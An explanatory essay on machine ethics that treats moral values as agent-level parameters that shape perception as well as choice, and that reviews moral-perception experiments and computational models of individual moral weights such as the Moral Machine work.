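# Modelling moral values as agent parameters that shape perception, and what this means for machine ethics

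## The question and the terms it needs

A moral value, such as fairness or care, is a lasting concern about how to treat other beings or what to protect. Machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines' behaviour, reasoning or motives ethical, has to determine what form such a concern takes in a machine. Designers often write a value as a rule or attach it to outcomes as a label. Another view is that a value is a lasting setting of the agent itself. Before the agent chooses what to do, this setting affects which beings it notices, what it takes them to be and how much they count.

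A designer might want a delivery robot to care for animals. If the robot comes across a dog lying on the pavement with an injured leg, steers round it and delivers its parcel on time, something has gone wrong, but the robot's path does not show what. Perhaps the camera software never detected the dog, or detected it but classified it as an obstacle, like a bollard or a bin. Or perhaps the robot recognised an animal in pain but gave the delivery higher priority.

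### Four kinds of ethical machine

In the 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor gave machine ethicists a vocabulary they still use. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to take the example of this kind from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are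 about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The delivery robot is already an ethical-impact agent, because whether it stops affects the dog. If it has an emergency brake, it is also an implicit ethical agent. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought they act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so people can still argue about whether an aircraft's autopilot is an agent at all. The field usually calls a machine that takes moral considerations into account an "artificial moral agent", but they use "ethical machines" to avoid that argument. More recently, Czyszczoń (2025) asked whether Moor's four kinds are still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. In the dog example, the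 problem is different because the scheme grades the machine as a whole and doesn't specify where in the machine a value sits. An implicit agent could have care for animals built into its brake, its route planner or its camera software, and these are very different designs.

### Rule, label, utility

The designer could write a rule that makes the robot stop and alert a rescue service if an injured animal lies within ten metres. A rule removes options, whatever else is at stake, and anyone can read it. But if the designer thought only of injuries, this rule won't cover an uninjured bird caught in netting. It won't help the dog either, unless another part of the robot has already recognised an injured animal. Rules can also demand too much. Moor remarks that Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, might require robots to roam the world looking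 for harm to prevent.

With labels, the designer instead tags the outcome "dog left in pain" as bad and "dog helped" as good, and the planner avoids outcomes tagged bad. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) defines morals in almost these terms, as the association of a good or bad label with combinations of actions and contexts. A label does not show how good or bad something is. If the parcel holds medicine that a patient needs within the hour, stopping and passing both lead to something tagged bad, and the planner cannot use the tags to rank the two options. For this reason, Boissier and colleagues add ethical principles, which reconcile the agent's morals with its desires and abilities to pick out an acceptable option.

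A utility function ranks outcomes directly by giving each one a number for how much the agent prefers it. Care for animals is one term in the sum that produces this number. Say that the delay from stopping lowers utility by 4, that stopping spares the dog 20 units of pain, and that *w* is the weight the robot gives a unit of animal pain. Stopping then beats passing by 20*w* − 4, so the robot stops whenever *w* is above 0.2. If the parcel is urgent and the delay lowers utility by 15, *w* has to exceed 0.75.

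Much current work on values in software agents takes this form. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give the agent a separate reward for each value at every step, so the reward is a vector (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) rather than a single number. An agent's value system, meaning its values and their relative importance to it, is a list of weights, and the agent tries to maximise the long-run total of *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ. The method uses demonstrations and preferences to learn what each value means in the domain and how much each agent cares about it. They tried it in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

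### The complaint about labels

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) argued that machine ethics had gone wrong by treating values as "inert labels" on actions or states of the world. Programmers attach a value to a particular option or plan, or turn it into a limit on what the agent may do, and either way the agent never reasons with the value. A robot that avoids the tagged outcome "dog left in pain" cannot judge an untagged outcome. It also cannot judge whether a by-law against stopping on pavements is a good one, which is the failure Montes and colleagues most want to repair. They distinguish norms, which belong to a whole society of agents, from values, which belong to each agent, and they want agents to assess norms by their consequences.

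Their remedy is to express each value as a goal that depends on context. For example, gender equality means equal pay and advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. Goals can be met to different degrees, and each has a threshold that reflects how much the agent cares. An agent that cares a great deal about economic equality acts when the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is only moderate, while one that cares little does not act even when the index is high.

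The complaint closely fits Boissier and colleagues' definition of morals. A year earlier, Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022) had made a related complaint in *AI and the Sense of Self*, that the field models ethics largely as constraints on a machine that satisfies or optimises something else. Montes and colleagues' version is too sweeping as a verdict on all of machine ethics. They cite only a handful of systems for it, whereas Tolmeijer and colleagues had counted 48 ethical machines by 2020. It also doesn't account for work that puts values into a reward function, where they do enter the agent's calculations. The remedy was a proposal with no implementation to test it. Still, it attaches values to the agent rather than the option, which is half of what the view of values as standing settings requires.

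The other half concerns timing. In the economic equality example, the agent first forms a picture of who has how much, and only then applies its value to that picture. The weights of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also apply after the agent has registered its situation.

### A parameter that enters perception

An agent-level parameter is a quantity or setting that belongs to the agent, stays in force across situations and differs between agents. Write θ (theta) for all such settings of one agent. The view that values shape perception then comes to two lines:

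percept = *f*(stimulus; θ)

action = *g*(percept; θ)

The stimulus is whatever reaches the sensors, here the pixels from the robot's camera. The function *f* is perception, which turns the pixels into a percept, the agent's record of what is in front of it, such as a kerb, a cyclist or a dog with an injured leg. The function *g* is choice, which takes the percept and returns an action. The semicolon separates inputs that change from moment to moment, such as the stimulus, from θ, which stays the same from street to street.

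Importantly, θ appears in both lines. A weight in a utility function is also an agent-level parameter, since it belongs to the agent and persists, but it appears only in the second line. Because θ is also in *f*, two robots with different values may disagree about what is on a street as well as what to do there. If θ were removed from *f*, they would see the same street and disagree only about what to do.

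A parameter of this kind gives the agent dispositions, which are tendencies to notice, feel or act in a certain way when the relevant conditions arise. On a street without animals, a robot with a high setting for animal care may behave exactly like one with a low setting. It is disputed whether either robot has the value or merely encodes it, although *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) holds that artificial agents can possess a moral model that steers them.

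The values in θ might be the ten in the best-known inventory, which the psychologist Schwartz sets out in *Basic Human Values*. He defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and vary in importance. The ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours share a motivation and opposites conflict. Power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence, and self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition. Samples from 67 nations support this structure, though people differ widely in which values they put first.

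The list is broader than morality, since it includes hedonism and power. It also makes finer distinctions than the phrase "care for animals" suggests. Benevolence covers people one is often in contact with, while universalism extends to all people and to nature, so concern for an unfamiliar dog on the pavement belongs under universalism. Boissier and colleagues note a later refinement to 19 values, which lists nature separately. AI researchers still start from the original ten. For example, *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences, rewrote the definitions for AI agents and kept only the values that concern relations with others.

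### Salience, construal and moral weight

Even with θ in place, "the agent's values shape how it perceives the dog" can mean several things.

Salience is how readily an entity (a person, an animal, a group, an object) gets the agent's attention. The robot's camera software might score every shape in view and discard those below a cut-off. If θ lowers the cut-off for animals, the dog is more likely to enter the record.

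Construal is what the agent takes the entity to be. Two robots may both register everything their cameras deliver, including a brown shape, 60 centimetres long, on the left of the path. One takes the shape to be an obstacle and plans a detour, while the other takes it to be a victim.

Moral weight, the *w* in the earlier sum, is how much the entity's interests count in the agent's valuation. Two robots may agree that an injured dog is in pain and still act differently, because one has *w* at 0.5 and the other at 0.1.

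The order matters because if the dog never enters the record, its 20 units of pain never enter the sum, and raising *w* from 0.1 to 100 changes nothing. The same holds if the robot has recorded the dog as an obstacle, because it assigns no pain to obstacles. A designer who raises the weight because the robot passes injured dogs may therefore be adjusting the wrong part of the system.

Psychologists make similar distinctions. Schwartz describes two women considering the same job offer. One attends to the freedom the job would give her and the other to its effect on her social life, and each defines the situation accordingly. He adds that even if both recognised the same opportunities and constraints, they would weigh them differently. Attention, definition of the situation and weight are close to salience, construal and moral weight, respectively. Little of this has to be deliberate, since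 Schwartz (2022) says that the impact of values on everyday decisions is rarely conscious.

Evidence that values predict behaviour does not distinguish between the three. In a laboratory game that Schwartz reports, 90 participants divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. The difference is large, but it is correlational and comes from a small sample. The choice to keep the money would look the same whether a participant hardly thought about the other person, saw them as a rival, or saw them as a fellow student and cared less.

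It is therefore easy to describe a model in perceptual language, and many models described this way change only moral weight. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024), for example, agents have a "perceived logical distance" to others, but this distance only determines how much another's payoff counts in the utility formula. The agents do not overlook anyone or mistake anyone for something else. Srinivasa and Deshmukh likewise give their agents a sense of self that affects only how they value payoffs. A modeller could move such a weight into the percept, as a tag on each entity, and say that the agent "sees" others as close or distant. If the tag is used only in the final sum, the agent's actions do not change. Philosophers raise a version of this worry about Iris Murdoch's idea of moral vision, and *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* considers whether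 a change of moral view is really a change in perception or whether the talk of vision is metaphor.

Each model or experiment needs the same check, which is to hold the stimulus fixed, change θ, and compare the records of what the agent perceives before it chooses. If the dog appears in only one record, θ has changed salience. If both records contain the dog but describe it differently, θ has changed construal. If the records match and only the actions differ, θ has affected the choice, through moral weight or something like the thresholds of Montes and colleagues.

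Watching behaviour is not enough to tell whether agents differ in what they see or in what they care about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour is already difficult, because many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. This is true even when the observer knows what situation the agent takes itself to be in. If perception may vary too, the observer has more explanations to rule out. An engineer can check the robot's log for the dog, but experimenters who study people have no such log and must find tasks in which differences in what people see show up separately from differences in what they care about.

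## Do people's moral values change what they see?

Philosophers claimed that values shape perception before psychologists had a way to test it. The best-known example comes from Iris Murdoch's essay *The Idea of Perfection*. A mother-in-law, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, noisy and juvenile, although she always behaves beautifully towards D. In time M suspects that the trouble lies with herself. She admits that she is old-fashioned, narrow-minded and jealous, and she looks again (quoted in Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*). She gradually comes to see D as spontaneous, gay and youthful. Murdoch calls M's effort "attention", a word she borrowed from the philosopher Simone Weil for a just and loving way of looking at someone.

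In Murdoch's example, M comes to see D differently but treats her no better than before, because she treated her perfectly well all along. Murdoch even lets the reader suppose that D has emigrated or died, so that M has no occasion to behave differently. If M has still done something morally good, then morality covers more than choices and actions, and the example makes a strong case that it does.

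The example is weaker as evidence about perception. If D is dead, M can no longer see her and is revising her memory and opinion of D. It is also unclear whether M's values have changed. She may have cared about fairness throughout, but jealousy kept her from judging D fairly. In that case, θ would have to include jealousy as well as fairness.

### McDowell on silencing

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell tied perception more closely to action. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires. In a passage quoted in *Perception as Input and as Reason for Action*, McDowell denies that this is blind habit or instinct, like the so-called courage of a lioness defending her cubs. The kind person acts as she does because the situation requires it, so she must be able to tell that it does. Being able to tell reliably is a form of knowledge, and McDowell calls the ability "a sort of perceptual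 capacity". The kind person need not think of her act as kind, or even have the concept of kindness, so on this account a person can have a value without applying its label to anything.

McDowell also holds that the virtuous person does not weigh the requirement against her other wishes. Suppose a woman on her way to a concert finds a lost child. A self-controlled person wants to hear the concert but stays because she decides that the child matters more. For McDowell's virtuous person, the concert is no longer a reason to walk on. Philosophers call this silencing, as opposed to outweighing. In the delivery robot's sum, a higher *w* makes the dog's pain outweigh the delay, but the 4 assigned to the delay stays in the sum, whereas silencing would remove it.

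If McDowell is right, two people can do the same thing for what looks like the same reason and still see the situation differently. On his view, a kind person's perception can also move her to act without a separate desire to be kind.

The argument depends heavily on silencing, which many philosophers find implausible. Missing a concert after months of looking forward to it is a real loss, and it seems odd that a good person shouldn't mind. But *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that critics who accept that acting virtuously can involve a real loss, and that a virtuous person may justifiably feel bad about it, have no principled reason to deny that she may also feel torn. If so, they can't use the absence of inner conflict to distinguish virtue from self-control.

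Silencing could also happen in the choice rule rather than in perception. A robot could record the delay correctly but have a choice rule that ignores delays whenever an animal is in pain. It would behave exactly like a robot that never registered the delay.

### Seeing or judging

In both Murdoch's example and McDowell's argument, moral "seeing" may be only a metaphor for judging. Visual illusions show that a thing can look a certain way even when a person believes otherwise. For example, two grey rectangles of equal luminance can look different even to someone who has measured them and knows that they match. M's case is not much like this. Her view of D lags behind her suspicion that she is prejudiced, but settled opinions also take time to change, so the lag does not show that her view is a perception rather than a judgement.

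*Seeing Wrongness* (2024) raises the objection against philosophers who explain moral perception through attention. It accepts that some mechanisms that direct attention are perceptual, but argues that in the experiments these philosophers cite, those mechanisms interact with cognitive ones, which explain most of the results.

Asking M whether D is vulgar would not show whether M's values change what she sees, because her answer would be a judgement either way. Psychologists therefore needed a task that had a right answer and did not ask participants for a moral opinion.

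### The moral pop-out effect

In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) used a lexical decision task, in which participants decide whether a string of letters flashed on a screen is a word. In three experiments, they mixed moral words such as "kill", "should" and "just" with non-moral words such as "die", "could" and "even", matched for length and frequency. Participants recognised the moral words more often, but only when the words stayed on screen for about 40 to 60 milliseconds, near the threshold of awareness. At shorter durations they could not see the words, and at longer ones they recognised nearly all of them. Differences in how arousing, pleasant or extreme the words were did not explain the effect.

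*Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (Gantman and Van Bavel, 2016) reports two further experiments with the same task, which indicate the size of the effect. In the first, 79 students at New York University saw each string for 40 milliseconds before a row of ampersands masked it. They recognised 63% of the moral words and 58% of the non-moral words. In the second, 85 students saw strings for between 20 and 100 milliseconds. At durations of 40 to 60 milliseconds, they recognised 75% of the moral words and 67% of the non-moral words. Outside that range, recognition did not reliably differ between the two kinds of word.

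An advantage of five to eight percentage points is modest, but the task suits the question well. A word's moral content doesn't affect the right answer, and someone who misses "kill" hasn't expressed a view about killing, so the result concerns salience.

### Robes and slippers

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, reproduced the effect with a longer list of moral words, so both sides agree that it occurs but dispute its cause. Firestone and Scholl noticed that the moral words are related in meaning ("law", "justice", "crime", "guilty", "jail"), whereas the non-moral words are not ("rule", "steel", "tired", "house"). People recognise "doctor" more easily after "nurse" than after "butter", because one word makes related words easier to retrieve from memory for a short time. Psychologists call this semantic priming. In the lexical decision task,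 "illegal" could prime "justice", while "limited" would not prime "house".

If priming is the cause, participants should recognise any set of related words more often than unrelated words, however trivial the subject. Firestone and Scholl therefore ran the task with words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and with words about transport, such as "car" and "passenger". Participants recognised both sets more often than unrelated words. *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* (Firestone, 2019) concludes that recognition involves both seeing a stimulus and matching it to something in memory, and that the advantage of moral words arises in the matching.

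The clothing experiment shows that a pop-out effect does not require moral content, so the 2014 experiments alone cannot distinguish a moral cause from a semantic one. Moral content could still contribute to the effect for moral words, since two causes can produce similar results.

### Does thought alter perception at all?

Psychologists have reported hundreds of cases in which desires, moods or beliefs seemed to change what people see, such as hills that look steeper to someone with a heavy backpack. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these cases is convincing evidence of such an effect, and they trace the errors to six recurring faults. For example, some experimenters mistake a change in judgement for a change in perception, and others let participants guess the purpose of the study.

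In an earlier experiment, people who recalled an unethical deed rated the room they were in as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment in *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found* (2014), but asked people to choose the grey patch that matched the room's brightness. If guilt made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the two changes would cancel out. People still chose darker patches, so recalling the deed had changed their answers without changing how the room looked.

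The finding that Black faces look darker than white faces of the same average luminance was a harder case for Firestone and Scholl. They blurred the photographs until most people thought the two faces were the same race, and those people still judged the blurred Black face to be darker. Shading alone could therefore produce the effect. Baker and Levin replied in 2016 that about 75% of people could name the races in the blurred photographs when they had to choose. Firestone answers that only the people who saw no difference in race matter to the argument, but this assumes that someone who reports no difference has not registered one.

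Even if Firestone and Scholl are right, θ could still enter the perception function *f* through attention and memory. They set aside changes in where people look or direct their attention, which they regard as ordinary and of little theoretical interest. But if a person looks towards the dog because she cares about animals, her values have affected what is salient to her. Similarly, if someone recognises "kill" because a moral concept was already active in memory, that concept has affected what she takes to be on the screen before she makes a choice, whether or not it affected her vision.

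In their reply to Firestone and Scholl, Gantman and Van Bavel object to a narrow definition of perception that excludes attention, inference and expectation. They say it reduces the subject "to sawdust" and would rather ask which stages of processing respond to motives. That question is more useful for a theory of agents, but asking it does not answer the objection about priming.

### Unsolved crimes

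On priming, Gantman and Van Bavel point out that Firestone and Scholl did not randomly assign participants to the moral, clothing and transport experiments, and only compared the results side by side. They also doubt that moral words prime each other as clothing words do, since "kill" names a violent act and "just" an abstract property, though both concern morality. They accept that memory plays some part but argue that motivation does too, as it does when hungry people recognise food words more often.

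The 2016 experiments were meant to isolate that motive. In the first, participants spent a minute looking at a mock advertisement from CrimeStoppers, an anonymous crime-reporting programme, that showed 11 wanted men. One group saw two of the faces marked "arrested", and the other saw eight. Participants who saw two arrests then recognised 61% of moral words and 53% of non-moral words, a gap of eight points. Those who saw eight arrests recognised 65% and 62%, a gap of three. In the second experiment, participants read a newspaper story about a killing, and only its last line differed. Near the threshold, the gap was ten points when the killer was still free and five when the police had caught him.

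Priming does not easily explain this, since the two versions of each text use almost the same words. If anything, the advertisement with eight arrests contains more words about justice. Gantman and Van Bavel also estimated the effect on the first trial, before any moral word in the task could have primed another, and found it in the group that had seen the version with two arrests. But that analysis was exploratory and used only one trial per participant.

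The statistical support is thin. The crucial comparison, between the gaps in the two groups, gave a *z* score of 1.94 in the first experiment, just under the usual cut-off of 1.96. The second experiment gave 1.93 across all durations and 2.02 for those near the perceptual threshold. The researchers also added 40 participants to the first experiment after analysing the first 39, which makes a false positive more likely.

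The first experiment's percentages also fit the explanation poorly. If unsolved murders made people more alert to moral words, the group that saw two arrests should have recognised more of them, but it recognised fewer (61% against 65%). The gap between moral and non-moral words was wider in this group because it did much worse on non-moral words. The second experiment did show the predicted pattern, with 79% of moral words recognised when the killer was free and 71% when he was not.

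Gantman and Van Bavel concede that their method cannot fully separate detecting a word from having its meaning ready in memory. They suspect that memory does not fully explain the effect, because readiness in memory should help however long a word is shown, and the effect appears only near the threshold. But any effect is also easiest to detect near the threshold, because participants already recognised 90% of words shown for 70 to 100 milliseconds and could see very little at 20 to 30 milliseconds. Someone still thinking about an uncaught killer may simply have words about crime in mind, as Firestone says of hungry people and food.

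### Timing in the brain

Brain recordings can show when the difference between moral and non-moral words arises. A 2020 experiment combined the lexical decision task with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The behavioural effect appeared again. Brain activity differed between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. The researchers place the moral difference after initial perceptual encoding but before later memory processing and response preparation.

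This timing partly supports both sides. The brain begins to distinguish moral from non-moral words only after it has begun to distinguish words from non-words, so the recordings do not support an effect on the earliest stages of vision. But the moral difference arises before the participant prepares an answer, and therefore before choice.

The timing remains uncertain. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, a 2025 feasibility study, found a larger response to morally charged words around 200 milliseconds and another between 400 and 800 milliseconds, and interpreted the early one as a possible pop-out effect. In 2026, *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* avoided the problem of mismatched word lists by showing readers the same target sentence in every condition and changing only the sentence before it, which made the target immoral, nonsensical or neutral. Any difference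 in response must come from how readers interpret the sentence in context. But this design tests how people understand text they can see clearly, which is closer to construal than to salience.

### Whose values?

Gantman and Van Bavel concluded in 2014 that moral beliefs and values may shape perceptual awareness. But their result was an average, and an average effect of moral words does not show that a person's own values set its size. Let *D* be one person's advantage for moral words, in percentage points, and let θ be how much that person cares about, say, fairness. A simple model is

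*D* = *a* + *b*θ + noise

Here *a* is the part of the advantage that everyone shares, and *b* is how much the advantage grows as a person cares more about morality. The pop-out experiments show that *D* is above zero on average. If values are parameters that shape perception, *b* must be above zero too. If *a* were 5 and *b* were 0, moral words would still have a five-point advantage, but it would be the same for someone who cares deeply about morality and someone indifferent to it, perhaps because both speak English and have read similar things.

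The CrimeStoppers experiment does not fill this gap, because the advertisement changed a temporary state in randomly assigned participants, whereas a value is a lasting difference between people. The experiment could at most show that motives affect recognition.

Work on justice sensitivity, a lasting tendency to react strongly to injustice, comes closer. Gantman and Van Bavel cite a 2011 study by Baumert and colleagues, in which participants first encountered an unjust situation. Those high in justice sensitivity then paid more attention to words about justice and were more likely to interpret an ambiguous situation as an injustice. The first effect concerns salience and the second concerns construal, and both vary with a trait of the person. The second is still open to the old objection, because interpreting a situation may be a form of judgment.

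In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, Yang, Luo and Zhang (2017) gave 27 participants the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The participants then watched a rapid stream of words for moral, disgusting or neutral behaviour while the researchers recorded the recognition potential, an electrical brain response that usually peaks 200 to 300 milliseconds after a meaningful stimulus.

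The more participants cared about harm, the more their response to moral words exceeded their response to neutral ones (*r* = −0.399, *p* = 0.043; negative because the response is a negative voltage). When the researchers split the group at the median, only the 14 people who cared more about harm responded more strongly to moral words than to neutral ones. The other 12 responded more strongly to disgusting words. Since participants rated moral and disgusting words as equally unpleasant and arousing, emotion alone does not explain the pattern.

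The view predicts this kind of result, but the result is fragile. Yang and colleagues tested several correlations, and this one was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The median split is not independent support, because it uses the same scores from the same people. Participants also had 250 milliseconds to see each word, so the experiment shows a stronger response to moral words, not that anyone noticed a word that others missed.

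Correlating people's values with their individual pop-out scores would be a natural next step, but the existing task is too noisy for that. The 2016 experiments used 82 real words. If half of them were moral, the score of a participant who recognises about 60% of words would vary by roughly 11 percentage points by chance, which is twice the average effect in the first experiment. To reduce this variation to three points, each participant would need to see more than 500 words of each kind.

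## Moral weights inferred from people's choices

People's choices are easier to measure than their responses to words flashed for 50 milliseconds, and researchers have used these choices to estimate each person's moral weights. These weights are agent-level parameters, but because researchers calculate them from choices, they may not reveal anything about what people perceive.

### Whom should the car spare?

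The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. Each session has 13 dilemmas, made from random combinations of 20 types of character, including girls, female doctors and dogs. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

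Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these answers to model individual respondents. They describe each outcome by the characters who survive, and then turn the characters into counts of 18 features, such as "old", "female" and "non-human". If two old men and an old woman survive, "old" has the value 3 and "female" the value 1. Each respondent has a weight vector **w**, which lists how much they value each feature. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its feature counts *x*:

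*u* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₈*x*₁₈

The probability that the respondent swerves depends on the difference in value between the two outcomes:

*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)), where *U* = *u*(swerve) − *u*(stay)

This is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the outcomes are equally good and approaches 1 as swerving becomes better.

Suppose only two weights matter, 1.0 for a human and 0.4 for a dog. With one human on one side and one dog on the other, the difference in total weight is 0.6, and the respondent spares the human with probability 0.65. A second dog cuts the difference to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. For a respondent who gives a dog 0.9, the probability is 0.52 with one dog and 0.31 with two, so she would usually save two dogs over one human.

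The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Someone with weights of 10 for a human and 4 for a dog also values a dog at 0.4 of a human, but spares one human over one dog more than 99% of the time. A large weight can therefore reflect how consistently a person chooses as well as how much she cares.

### Learning about one person from others

Thirteen answers are too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that people in the same group, such as a country, have similar values. In their model, the weights of respondent *i* come from a normal distribution around the average of group *g*:

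**w***ᵢ* ~ Normal(**w***ᵍ*, **Σ***ᵍ*)

The matrix **Σ***ᵍ* describes how much group members differ in the weight they give each feature, and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a respondent's answers about infants help to predict her answers about pregnant women. The method uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the group average and the matrix together with everyone's individual weights. When a respondent's answers provide little evidence about a weight, her estimate stays close to the group average, and it moves away as she provides more.

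To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They drew samples of between 4 and 128 people and treated each sample as one group. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, used it to predict the other five, and compared its predictions with those of three simpler models. The first used one set of character weights for everybody, the second used one set of feature weights for everybody, and the third gave each person separate weights but ignored the group.

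Kim and colleagues plot the accuracy of the four models but do not give the figures. The hierarchical model improved steadily as the sample grew. The model that estimated each person's weights separately, with no group level, did not improve because it used no information from other people. The hierarchical model was also more accurate than the model with shared feature weights, which suggests that people's moral weights differ enough to be worth estimating individually. The pop-out experiments could not show such differences among their participants.

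A weighted sum still doesn't fully capture people's choices. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted one to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. This baseline model added up the characters' utilities and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. With enough data, a neural network predicted the decisions better, so the baseline made systematic errors. Agrawal and colleagues looked for these errors by comparing the baseline with the network rather than with the raw data, where the largest disagreements may be noise. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants appeared to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, although both models predicted the opposite.

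Adding principles about how the two sides differed, for instance in age or sex, closed much of the gap. A character's influence on the choice therefore seems to depend partly on who is on the other side. This could be an effect of salience, since age stands out when one side is all children and the other all old people. Respondents could also be following a rule about age that they apply only when age distinguishes the two sides.

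### Unusual people

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, suspects that Kim and colleagues chose their distributions mainly for convenience. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it treats people far from the average as very rare. If most members of a group value a dog at about 0.4 and one member values it at 0.9, the model will pull its estimate of her value towards 0.4 unless she answers many questions. Sivill sees no conclusive evidence that moral values cluster around a group norm.

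Sivill also distrusted answers from a game-like website, and refitted the model to data from a German laboratory study instead. Participants in that study drove a car in virtual reality and chose between two lanes when male figures of various ages stood in both. The model predicted 82% of decisions. Accuracy improved when Sivill used a looser assumption, a half-Cauchy distribution, for how much weights vary between people. Also giving the weights themselves a heavier-tailed distribution produced the best result on one split of the data, but the results were less stable across splits.

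These results come from a different task with only six features, so the 82% is weak evidence of how well the model predicts answers on the Moral Machine. They do show that the estimates depend on assumptions unrelated to ethics. This matters most for people with unusual values, because data from other people is least useful for estimating their weights.

### Other people's utility as part of one's own

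Moral Machine respondents decide between other people's lives. Kim and colleagues built on an earlier model that also includes the agent's own interests, which Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) set out in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. It starts from a selfish agent whose utility is simply her own welfare. A moral agent's utility then includes the utilities of others, which is why they call it recursive:

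*Uᵢ* = (1 − γ*ᵢ*)*Rᵢ* + γ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* α*ᵢⱼRⱼ*

Here *Rᵢ* is agent *i*'s own welfare, *Rⱼ* is the welfare of another person *j*, and the sum covers everyone else. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how much the agent cares about others in general, from 0 for a completely selfish agent to 1 for one who ignores her own welfare. The weight α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about each particular person.

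An agent can't learn a separate α for every person she might meet. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive it from weights on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards friends and others who cooperate with her) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). If Ann's weights are 0.5 for self, 0.3 for kin and 0.2 for all people, γ is 0.5. Her sister gets an α of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and a stranger gets 0.2. If Ann can give up 4 units of welfare to give someone else 10, helping her sister changes Ann's utility by 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so she tends to help. For a stranger, the change is −1, so she tends not to. A cousin she has never met gets the same α as her sister, since both are kin.

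The model also explains how a child could learn such weights from others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups and a learner who mostly watched her relatives and her own group. She soon inferred how they weighted the principles but remained uncertain about the other group. The learner then adjusts her own weights, partly to match those of people she values and partly to fit her own feelings. If she grows fond of one outsider, for example, she may come to value the outsider's whole group more. This account of moral change is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it comes from simulations.

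Perception could enter this model in the judgement that someone is kin or belongs to the in-group, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat both as known facts. If Ann's values affected whom she saw as part of her group, she and a friend with identical weights might treat the same neighbour differently. Kim and colleagues also convert characters into features the same way for every respondent. If one respondent sees an old man mainly as frail and another mainly as a jaywalker, the model can represent this only as a difference in **w**. Neither model can reveal an effect of values on perception, because neither allows perception to vary with values.

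### The price of someone else's welfare

Psychologists measure a similar weight by asking people to divide money. The welfare trade-off ratio, written λ (lambda), is how much of her own welfare a person would give up to raise another person's welfare by one unit. Her utility is then

*u* = own payoff + λ × the other's payoff

Ann's γ is 0.5, so her λ for each person equals her α, which is 0.5 for her sister and 0.2 for a stranger.

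Researchers usually infer moral weights from a series of choices. *Why Motive Matters* gives examples such as $5 for you or $10 for your friend. The amount offered to the participant rises until she takes it for herself. If she gives up $10 but not $15 so that a friend gets $10, she weights the friend's money between 1 and 1.5 times as much as her own. Further questions can narrow this range.

*An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) replaced the series with a single slider that changes both the participant's payoff and the other person's. At position *x*, each further unit for the other person reduces her own payoff by *x* units. She should stop where *x* equals λ, because beyond that point she loses more than the other person's gain is worth to her.

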